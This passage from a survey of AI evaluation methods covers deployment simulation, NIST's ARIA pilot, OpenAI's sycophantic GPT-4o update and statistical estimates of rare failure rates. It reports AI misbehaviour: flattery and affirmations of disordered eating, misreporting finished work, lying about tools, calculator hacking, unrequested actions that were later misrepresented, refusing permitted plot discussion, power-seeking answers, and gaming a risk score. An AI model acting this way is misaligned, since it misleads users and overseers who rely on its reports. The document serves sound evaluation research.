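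### WildChat as a substitute for real traffic

The comparison also depends on whether WildChat resembles current use. To check this, Sheahan and Carroll ran a deployment simulation with public conversations instead of private ones. They gave about 100,000 WildChat conversations to five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and had GPT-5 Thinking check the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared how often each kind occurred with its rate in the models' real conversations.

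The predicted rates were off by a factor of about 3.6 on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. A fault that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies might therefore have been predicted in anywhere from about 1 to 110. That is too imprecise for many purposes, but it is precise enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, since the rates covered four orders of magnitude. The errors were about 1.9 times as large as those from simulations with OpenAI's own recent traffic.

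Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll also hid it from the judge. The average error rose only to a factor of 4.0. Predictions of concealed uncertainty worsened most, presumably because the judge could no longer see what the model had doubted.

WildChat was less successful at ranking models on one fault at a time. Within a category, the average rank correlation between WildChat rates and production rates was 0.57. With five models, a correlation of 0.6 could mean that three of the ten pairs are in the wrong order. So WildChat agreed better with Petri, a different kind of test, than with real use of the same models. That is less surprising given that the Petri comparison used totals over all faults, which are less noisy, and included models from several companies, which are easier to tell apart than successive versions from one. Still, Petri's correlation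 of 0.973 with WildChat can't be taken as its correlation with real use.

The predictions were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as misreporting finished work, promising to carry on in the background and lying about tools. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Because 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably account for most of that difference. The prediction for one of the six, calculator hacking, was accurate, since GPT-5.1 did it about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use.

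The production rates came from ChatGPT, where long agentic tasks are much less common than in a coding tool. WildChat would probably be even worse at predicting failures in a coding tool. Petri's scenarios, by contrast, often give the target model tools and let it act. In the tests for Petri 2.0, Grok 4 repeatedly took actions that nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. A model can't do this in a short chat without tools, so the agreement between the rankings provides evidence about chatbots but very little about agents.

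By December 2026, OpenAI was using both approaches on its own models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three methods: fixed tests, monitoring (which includes deployment simulation) and adversarial auditing.

### NIST's three levels of testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed its evaluation to connect tests with ordinary use. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) write in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that following the same tasks through three levels of testing should show how an application's capabilities connect to its risks, and its risks to its effects on people. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

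Each application did one or more of three tasks, which stand in for more serious ones.

- TV Spoilers: discuss a television series without revealing anything after a given episode. This represents guarding private or dangerous information.
- Meal Planner: suggest food that suits a person's diet, allergies and preferences. This represents serving different groups of people equally well.
- Pathfinder: plan a trip using real places, routes and events. This represents avoiding hallucinations.

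In model testing, NIST sent a few fixed prompts, such as a request for the plot of *Friends* up to a certain episode. Red teamers tried to make the application break its rules. NIST (2025) suggested, for example, that they get the travel planner to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers used the applications for their own purposes, asking about a series they wanted to watch or a trip they might take.

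Seven annotators then examined 508 dialogues from the pilot. They recorded whether the application broke its rules, whether its information was current and useful, and, for conversations with people, how natural and relevant the replies were. In the larger of two sets of answers on rule-breaking, annotators recorded 185 violations, found none in 445 cases, and couldn't decide in another 111.

The human testers also filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated how helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying the information was. Red teamers counted their attacks and successes, estimated how much effort a violation took and rated how coherent and relevant the replies were.

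### Combining the evidence in a measurement tree

NIST combined these results using measurement trees, which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Branching Out*. Each number in a measurement tree summarises the numbers below it, so a reader can trace a total back to its sources. Greenberg and colleagues put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk, and combined them in stages.

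In the meal planner's red teaming, the annotators' items averaged 3.74 and the red teamers' own answers averaged 3.05, which gave a red-teaming score of 3.39. The score at the top of the tree is the highest of the three levels' scores, which for the meal planner was 6.30, from model testing.

Greenberg and colleagues published trees for three applications, based on 196 annotated sessions and questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The table gives their scores, and its last two rows are averages of the five annotation items used at all three levels, calculated from NIST's figures.

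| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Red teaming, five shared items | 3.04 | 3.74 | 3.41 |
| Field testing, five shared items | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

The travel planner scored worst in red teaming, the TV guide in field testing and the meal planner in model testing. These results differ partly because the scores were put together differently. Red teamers and field testers answered different questions, and model testing had no questionnaire. On the five questions that both groups answered, all three applications did worse with red teamers than with field testers, as expected, since red teamers try to cause problems.

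The TV guide's poor field score came from its users' ratings. They strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, but rated it only at the midpoint of the scale for being helpful, complete and satisfying. The poor score depends on Greenberg and colleagues' choice to take the median of the field testers' five items rather than the mean. With the mean, the users' score would fall from 5.00 to 3.33 and the field-testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46, slightly below the red-teaming score.

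Even so, it illustrates how an application can avoid the tested fault and still be mediocre. A red team's violation count might not show which problem an application has, because NIST counts both withholding permitted information and revealing forbidden information as violations. Two TV guides could have the same number of violations, one because it gave away endings and the other because it refused to discuss the plot.

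The meal planner showed the opposite pattern, scoring much worse on scripted prompts than with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may struggle with automated single prompts, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. The shared items are evidence against the first explanation, because the annotators also rated the field conversations much better (2.84 against 6.30).

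The prompts are a more likely cause. This task had only eight, of which seven were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July and the eighth asked whether the ingredients shouldn't include cheese. If the application received that last question without the earlier conversation, it had little chance of answering well. Greenberg and colleagues also note that these high scores came from small samples.

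### Whether one level can predict another

In this design, a red team and ordinary testers use the same application for the same task, and the same annotation items apply to both sets of conversations. With enough applications per task, NIST could test whether an application's number of violations in red teaming predicts its number in field testing.

The pilot was far too small to show whether red-teaming results predict field-testing results. Each organisation could submit only one application per task, so no task could have had more than five applications. The three published examples each did a different task, and NIST warns that comparing their scores is not meaningful. On the shared items, red teaming and field testing rank the three in the same order, but two unrelated rankings of three applications would agree by chance one time in six. The trees also don't show how uncertain the scores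 are, which is why Greenberg and colleagues advise against using them to rank models.

NIST's figures allow comparisons between testing levels within one application. These can show that the meal planner did better with people than with scripted prompts, but not whether applications that score worse in red teaming also score worse in use. The field tests also only approximated ordinary use, since NIST gave the testers their tasks.

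NIST's *ARIA Design Document* says the institute plans to publish anonymised dialogues after each series of evaluations, which would let other researchers score them in their own way. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this type. A round with 20 applications doing the same task could show whether red-teaming results predict field-testing results, if annotators scored conversations from both with the same items and didn't know which came from red teamers.

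## The GPT-4o update that passed quality checks and flattered users

NIST's TV guide avoided the fault its testers were looking for and was still mediocre. A model can also do well on general measures of quality but have a serious fault that nobody measured. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, did well in quality checks but flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

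### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI explained the incident in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback clearly showed that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

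OpenAI says that as well as flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the withdrawal, cites a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. This was in effect a small adversarial test, so it doesn't show how common such replies were.

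### Four checks before the release

OpenAI's second account describes the checks that an update normally goes through and how this one did.

| Check | What OpenAI looks at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects like suicide and health | Not reported, but they didn't stop the release |
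| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of real users | The users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model comes across in conversation | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

The safety evaluations were the closest of the four to adversarial testing, but they mainly checked whether the model would help someone with bad intentions. A model can refuse to help such people and still tell a well-meaning user that a bad plan is good. OpenAI also had tests for hallucinations and deception, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to block releases. It reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new features, and had expected this update to be fairly subtle.

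None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between good quantitative results and a few testers' impressions. It released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### How user approval can reward flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals are used to score the model's replies. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

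To see how the weakening could work, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and training compares two possible replies using a weighted average of the main signal and user approval.

| | Main signal | User approval | Reward with 20% weight on approval | Reward with 50% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank reply | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering reply | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

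Training favours the flattering reply over the frank one once approval has more than a third of the weight. An A/B test would then show approval rising from 5 to 9, so the change would look like a success. The test would miss the mistake because it measures much the same thing that training increased.

User approval is still useful in training. When someone asks for help with a broken spreadsheet, a thumbs-down usually means the answer didn't work, so training on the same signal can improve those answers. An update can therefore make a model more useful on most requests and more flattering on the rest, and both changes will raise its average rating. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who rate a model's replies instead of improving the replies. Any quality measure based on preference, including Chatbot Arena, has this weakness. Among the 26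 chat models that Ren and colleagues compared, the more capable ones tended to be both better liked and more sycophantic.

Experiments with people show the same conflict. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which 11 models approved of users' behaviour 49 percentage points more often than other people did. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, those who had talked to a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

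*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar result from Hall and Hart, who had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot. People enjoyed the chatbot more when it was instructed to agree with them, but those whose chatbot was instructed to challenge them felt they had learned more and explained their thinking at greater length. A popular chatbot with its default settings had about the same effects as the agreeable one. A company that A/B tested the agreeable and challenging chatbots would have released the agreeable one. Neither experiment measured whether the advice was correct, and feeling that you have learned something is weak evidence that you have. But both show that the chatbot users prefer can give them less of other things they want from advice.

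### What a sycophancy test would have added

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three kinds of sycophancy test. In the first, the model answers a factual question and then faces four increasingly forceful rebuttals, from a simple objection to one with citations. This test measures the rate of "regressive sycophancy", which is how often the model gives up a right answer for a wrong one. In the second, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. The third tests for social sycophancy, which is excessive approval of what users do and how they see themselves.

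Running such a test on both the old and the new GPT-4o would have given OpenAI a number to weigh against the A/B result. The testers who thought the model felt off had no such number. But a test of whether the model stuck to facts under pressure might have missed the April update's worst replies, which concerned feelings and plans. A test of social sycophancy would have been more likely to catch them. OpenAI's accounts don't give the withdrawn model's score on either kind of test.

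The length of the test conversations also matters. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in multi-turn conversations, and 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a test of only that reply would have missed them.

*FIGS* also includes 390 scenarios designed to elicit sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserves validation. The 110 work like the harmless requests in an over-refusal test. When the researchers instructed the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell sharply, but every model's failure rate rose in the scenarios where the user deserved validation.

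| | Sycophantic failures, normal instructions | Sycophantic failures, accuracy first | Failures to validate, normal instructions | Failures to validate, accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |

For GPT-6 Astra, the instruction prevents 24.3 failures per 100 conversations of the first type and causes 14.6 failures per 100 conversations of the second type. If the two kinds of failure count equally, it helps only when more than about 38% of conversations are of the first type. The real threshold is probably higher, because about half of the new cases of failing to validate the user were severe, while nearly all of the remaining sycophantic failures were mild.

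### Sycophancy tests and real traffic

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported scores on a targeted test made up of fixed messages that resembled production traffic and could draw a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured real use in early A/B tests, where sycophantic replies were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paid users.

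The drop from 0.145 to 0.052 is 64%, so the targeted test predicted the direction of the change correctly and its size almost correctly. SimpleQA was far worse at predicting how much factual errors would fall in the same family of models.

The agreement between the test and the live measurement is less impressive if the same judge scored both. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and it doesn't say whether one judge produced all three sets of scores. If so, the model might partly have learned to avoid what that judge scores as flattery, which would have improved both measures even if it still flattered users in ways the judge missed. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 system card, raises a related worry that training against obvious sycophancy will eventually make it harder to notice, though it still counts the short-term change as a large improvement.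 OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the withdrawn version, so the comparison doesn't show how bad the April update was.

OpenAI didn't report a sycophancy score for GPT-5.1, and sycophancy isn't one of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked. The best later evidence concerns two related faults, encouraging emotional reliance on the chatbot and reinforcing delusions or mania (which OpenAI lists under mental health). In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to better handle conversations where these faults can arise. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI then made tests for both faults a standard part of its pre-release checks.

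OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compare these tests with measurements from live trials. The table adds the GPT-5 result and the production rates for GPT-5.4, and compares each model with its predecessor.

| Model and fault | Targeted test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main, sycophancy | Much better | Much better |
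| GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health | Slightly worse | Slightly better (low confidence) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, mental health | Better | Slightly better (low confidence) |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse (low confidence) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better (high confidence) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, mental health | Better | Worse |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, emotional reliance | Better | Much worse |
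| GPT-5.5 Instant, emotional reliance | Worse (not significant) | No increase seen |

The test and real use moved in the same direction in three of the eight rows and in opposite directions in four. Several of the changes are too small to mean much, because these failures are rare and the live trials were small. But OpenAI was confident about the improvement in emotional reliance with GPT-5.1 Thinking, and the rate more than doubled with GPT-5.4. In both cases, the targeted tests moved in the opposite direction.

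OpenAI explains that its tests and its live measurements capture different things. For GPT-5.1, the tests used conversations close to a worst case, typically very long ones in which a past model had already behaved badly. Live measurements also reflect changes in how people use the product. The GPT-5 sycophancy test used messages more like ordinary traffic, and the change it had to detect was large. Either difference could explain why that test did better. After GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI said it would investigate the disparities between its tests and its live results.

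Anthropic built its test from real conversations. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), it sampled a million and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. An automatic judge found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back.

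Anthropic used these patterns to write training scenarios about relationships. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Each new model was given part of a conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved on other subjects. Some of the improvement may come from how Anthropic chose the conversations, as with any test built from old failures. Anthropic didn't report how often Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in ordinary use after its release, so outsiders can't tell whether that rate also halved.

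### Whether someone has to suspect the fault first

Targeted tests can find faults that barely change an average. In Anthropic's figures, about 6% of conversations asked for personal guidance, 12% of those concerned relationships, and a quarter of those were sycophantic, or about 0.18% of all conversations. If half of the relationship conversations were sycophantic instead, the share of all conversations would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. A small A/B test of overall satisfaction would have almost no chance of detecting this increase, even if the people who got the advice disliked it.

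OpenAI suspected before the April update that GPT-4o might be sycophantic, but it hadn't made testing for sycophancy part of its release process. Its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Outside researchers had been publishing tests for it, and OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users. A sceptic could fairly object that, in general, a targeted test helps only developers who already suspect the fault, and that the missing test is easy to name afterwards. That objection is weak here because OpenAI had already identified the risk.

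The objection is stronger for the question of where the fault would do harm. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus. A sycophancy test written in 2024 might have focused on disputed facts and political opinions. Less targeted methods can help here. Anthropic already measured sycophancy, but only a random sample of conversations showed which subjects were worst. An automated audit of simulated traffic later found calculator hacking without instructions to look for it.

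Some of the expert testers who tried the GPT-4o update in April 2025 noticed that its behaviour seemed off. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the update even without a test for sycophancy.

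## Estimating how often rare failures will occur

The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update was common enough for some testers to notice that something was off. But many of the failures that worry developers most are so rare that an ordinary test will probably contain none. Even deployment simulation is too small to measure the rarest, which could still occur many times a day among the billions of messages people send. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how common a failure is from a few examples, or from none.

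### Tests with no failures

Suppose that a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If it fails each prompt with probability p, and the prompts are independent, its chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^520. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^520 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57%. (Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer.)

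A perfect score is therefore good evidence against a failure rate above 0.57%, but lower rates remain quite possible. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59.4% chance (0.999^520) of getting a perfect score. The table shows this chance for other failure rates and test sizes, as calculated in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
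|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A test with no failures is good evidence against common faults. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts for a failure rate of 0.1%, and about 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%, which is far more than the public test sets contain.

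A perfect score also barely helps distinguish two models when both fail very rarely. On a 520-prompt test, a model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get a perfect score as one that fails 1% of the time. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

These figures assume independent prompts, but people often write test prompts by varying a few templates. A model that doesn't fail on one version of a template probably won't fail on the others. If each template has ten versions and the correlation between results within a template is 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, since 520/(1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 274. The upper bound then rises to roughly 1.1%.

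Developers also don't always report how often individual replies fail, which matters to users because they get one reply at a time. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 prompts. But it collected five replies to each prompt, so the share of such replies could be anywhere from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%).

### Red teams that succeed against every model

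A red team that searches for failures can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts, but only if it succeeds more often against unacceptably risky models than against acceptable ones. Let q₁ be the chance that it gets a failure from an unacceptably risky model, and q₀ the chance for an acceptable model. Finding no failures multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptably risky by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

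In the paper's example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so the factor is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be risky or acceptable should now put the chance that it is risky at 10%. A fixed test meant to distinguish failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower their estimate as much.

If the red team succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, the factor is 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the red team's result gives no evidence either way (last row).

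| Succeeds against risky models | Succeeds against acceptable models | Chance the model is risky, if the red team fails | Chance the model is risky, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 51% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

An attack success rate corresponds to only one of the first two columns, so it isn't enough to tell a reader which row applies. The bottom row is plausible, since attackers in Gray Swan's 2025 competition made every model fail.

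The percentages in the table are only illustrations, and few developers could supply real ones. To measure q₁, a developer has to run the same red team against a model known to have the fault. Companies often build such models, but they rarely report how often their red teams catch the fault. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

A developer who has these figures can still misuse them by counting every prompt as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need another person to start from scratch.

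### From test prompts to real queries

So far, p has been the failure rate on the tester's prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also compares two popular test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity between prompts within the test sets was 0.18 when measured by their words and 0.19 when a neural network compared their meaning. Between test prompts and real queries, it was about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

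That gap is unsurprising, since people ask chatbots about so many things that two random real queries probably wouldn't resemble each other much either. The real queries also came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tests differ from what attackers send. By other measures of distance, the two test sets were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a typical harmful request in one set differs from a typical one in the other.

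We can't use a perfect test score to bound the failure rate in real use unless we assume something about how the two are related. F(Q) is the failure rate on the tester's inputs, and F(P) is the rate on users' inputs. If the tester never tries some kind of request that users send, the model could fail on every request of that kind while F(Q) stays at zero. If nearly all real requests are of that kind, F(P) could be close to 100%.

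It would be enough to assume that no request is more than M times as likely in real use as in the test, or P(x) ≤ M × Q(x) for every x. Then F(P) = Σ P(x) f(x) ≤ M × Σ Q(x) f(x) = M × F(Q). With M = 10, an upper bound of 0.57% on the test becomes 5.7% in real use. But no finite M works if there is even one request that users might send and the tester never would, and a similarity score of 0.057 doesn't help in choosing M.

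### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

A stronger assumption is that the test and real use draw their queries from the same distribution and differ only in the number of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, uses this assumption to forecast failures among tens of thousands of queries from a test of a few hundred.

An ordinary test records whether each reply was bad. Jones and colleagues instead used each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour (f(x) in the earlier notation). Two queries might both get refusals in a test even though one would elicit the behaviour once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. Measuring these probabilities shows how close a model is to failing before it has failed. Their method for forecasting rare failures has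 five steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a test of 100 to 1,000 queries.
2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about 0.1% for the highest score and 1% for the tenth highest.
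4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line. Among n queries, the highest score should be near the one that a share of 1/n reaches, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

As an invented example, suppose the line passes through a score of −3.0 at one query in 100 and −2.5 at one in 1,000. The worst query in a test of 1,000 then has an elicitation probability of about one in 200,000, so the test would almost certainly record no failures. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast score for the worst of 90,000 queries is about −1.52. That is a probability of 1%, about 2,000 times that of the worst query in the test.

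The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three shapes. If that shape is the Gumbel distribution, log S is almost a straight line at high scores. The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores have this shape, and Jones and colleagues expected it partly by analogy with how models improve during training. The main evidence for the method is therefore how well it forecasts.

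They tested it on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would answer with one specific harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with those from a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

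| | Straight line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In many of these cases, the forecast and true probabilities were both tiny, so the error may not matter in practice. The mean error fell from about 2.0 powers of ten in tests with 100 queries to 1.3 in tests with 1,000.

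The probability of one exact sentence is a poor estimate of the probability of a harmful answer, because a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability of eliciting that term were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether the probability would exceed 50%. The method also did well at forecasting how often Claude would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not reflect what a model would do in a real situation.

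The total risk across many queries can be high even when the riskiest single query is unlikely to produce a harmful reply. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk from 1,000 queries with a mean error of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

### When the worst queries are of a different kind

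The forecast can be badly wrong even if the test and real use share a distribution. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that is far more likely to cause the failure than anything else. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while 90,000 real queries would contain about nine. The line would then describe only the ordinary queries and leave out the ones most likely to cause the failure.

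In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real WildChat prompts labeled toxic in the dataset. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time. This may be because they generated the queries for each substance by repeatedly giving one model the same instruction, which probably made the queries much more alike than prompts from thousands of real users.

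A small difference between the test and real use can have the same effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures but have very different worst cases. Adding two exceptionally dangerous queries to every 90,000 would hardly change any average but would completely change the maximum. Jones and colleagues didn't test how well their method works under such changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

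Schwarzer and Niekum changed the models instead of the forecast, training them so that their highest scores would lie closer to the line. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a password-guarding game and about 3 on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

### Importance weighting

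Red teams don't draw their inputs from the users' distribution, and they would find few failures if they did. But a deliberately skewed sample can still give an unbiased estimate of the users' failure rate if the tester knows how skewed it is. The reason is that

F(P) = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

In importance weighting, the tester draws inputs from Q but counts a failure on input x as P(x)/Q(x) failures. If a request is ten times as common in the test as in real use, a failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure.

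Suppose 1% of users' requests are for court cases that support an argument, and a model often invents them. A tester tries 1,000 of these requests and 1,000 others.

| | Share of users' requests | Share of tests | Failures | Weight of each failure | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for court cases | 1% | 50% | 200 | 0.02 | 4.00 |
| All other requests | 99% | 50% | 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
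| Total | 100% | 100% | 201 | | 5.98 |

The unweighted failure rate is 201 out of 2,000, or about 10%. The weighted rate is 5.98 out of 2,000, or 0.3%, which is what users would see if the model fails on 20% of requests for court cases and 0.1% of the rest.

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but any particular one can be far off. A third of the estimate here comes from the single failure among the other requests. If the tester had seen no failures among them, the estimate would have been 0.2%, and with two it would have been 0.4%. Skewing the sample therefore helps most when nearly all the failures are in the part the tester enlarged. If the tester leaves out a kind of request on which the model fails, no weighting can correct for it. A common safeguard is to draw some of the sample from P.

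Sampling more heavily where a model tends to fail can work very well in mathematics, because the failures can be highly concentrated. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. A program that learned where the failures were and sampled more heavily there needed up to 156 times fewer answers than random sampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely.

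Kim and colleagues found that the failure rates of models with more than 99.9% accuracy could still differ by a factor of 2.4. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. Both would have looked nearly perfect on an ordinary benchmark. Sampling that concentrates on failures can therefore also measure ordinary quality, as long as quality means getting one type of problem right. However, the study counted every version of a problem equally, and real users wouldn't send them equally often. Kim and colleagues also left out some combinations of model and problem because they had seen too few failures to make an estimate.

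*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied much rarer events in very small models. It estimated how often a random input would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). Wu and Hilton ran each model on about four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain random sampling would almost always have found nothing.

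Two of their methods searched for inputs that produced the token and then weighted the results. The other two measured the model's internal activity on random inputs and extrapolated to the extremes. All four did better than random sampling, and the two search methods did best.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator in this way, as long as someone can calculate the weights. That is easy in their experiments, where they chose the probability of every input, but nearly impossible with a human red team, because nobody knows how likely a given tester or user is to write a particular prompt. Without those probabilities, a list of successful attacks can't be turned into a failure rate.

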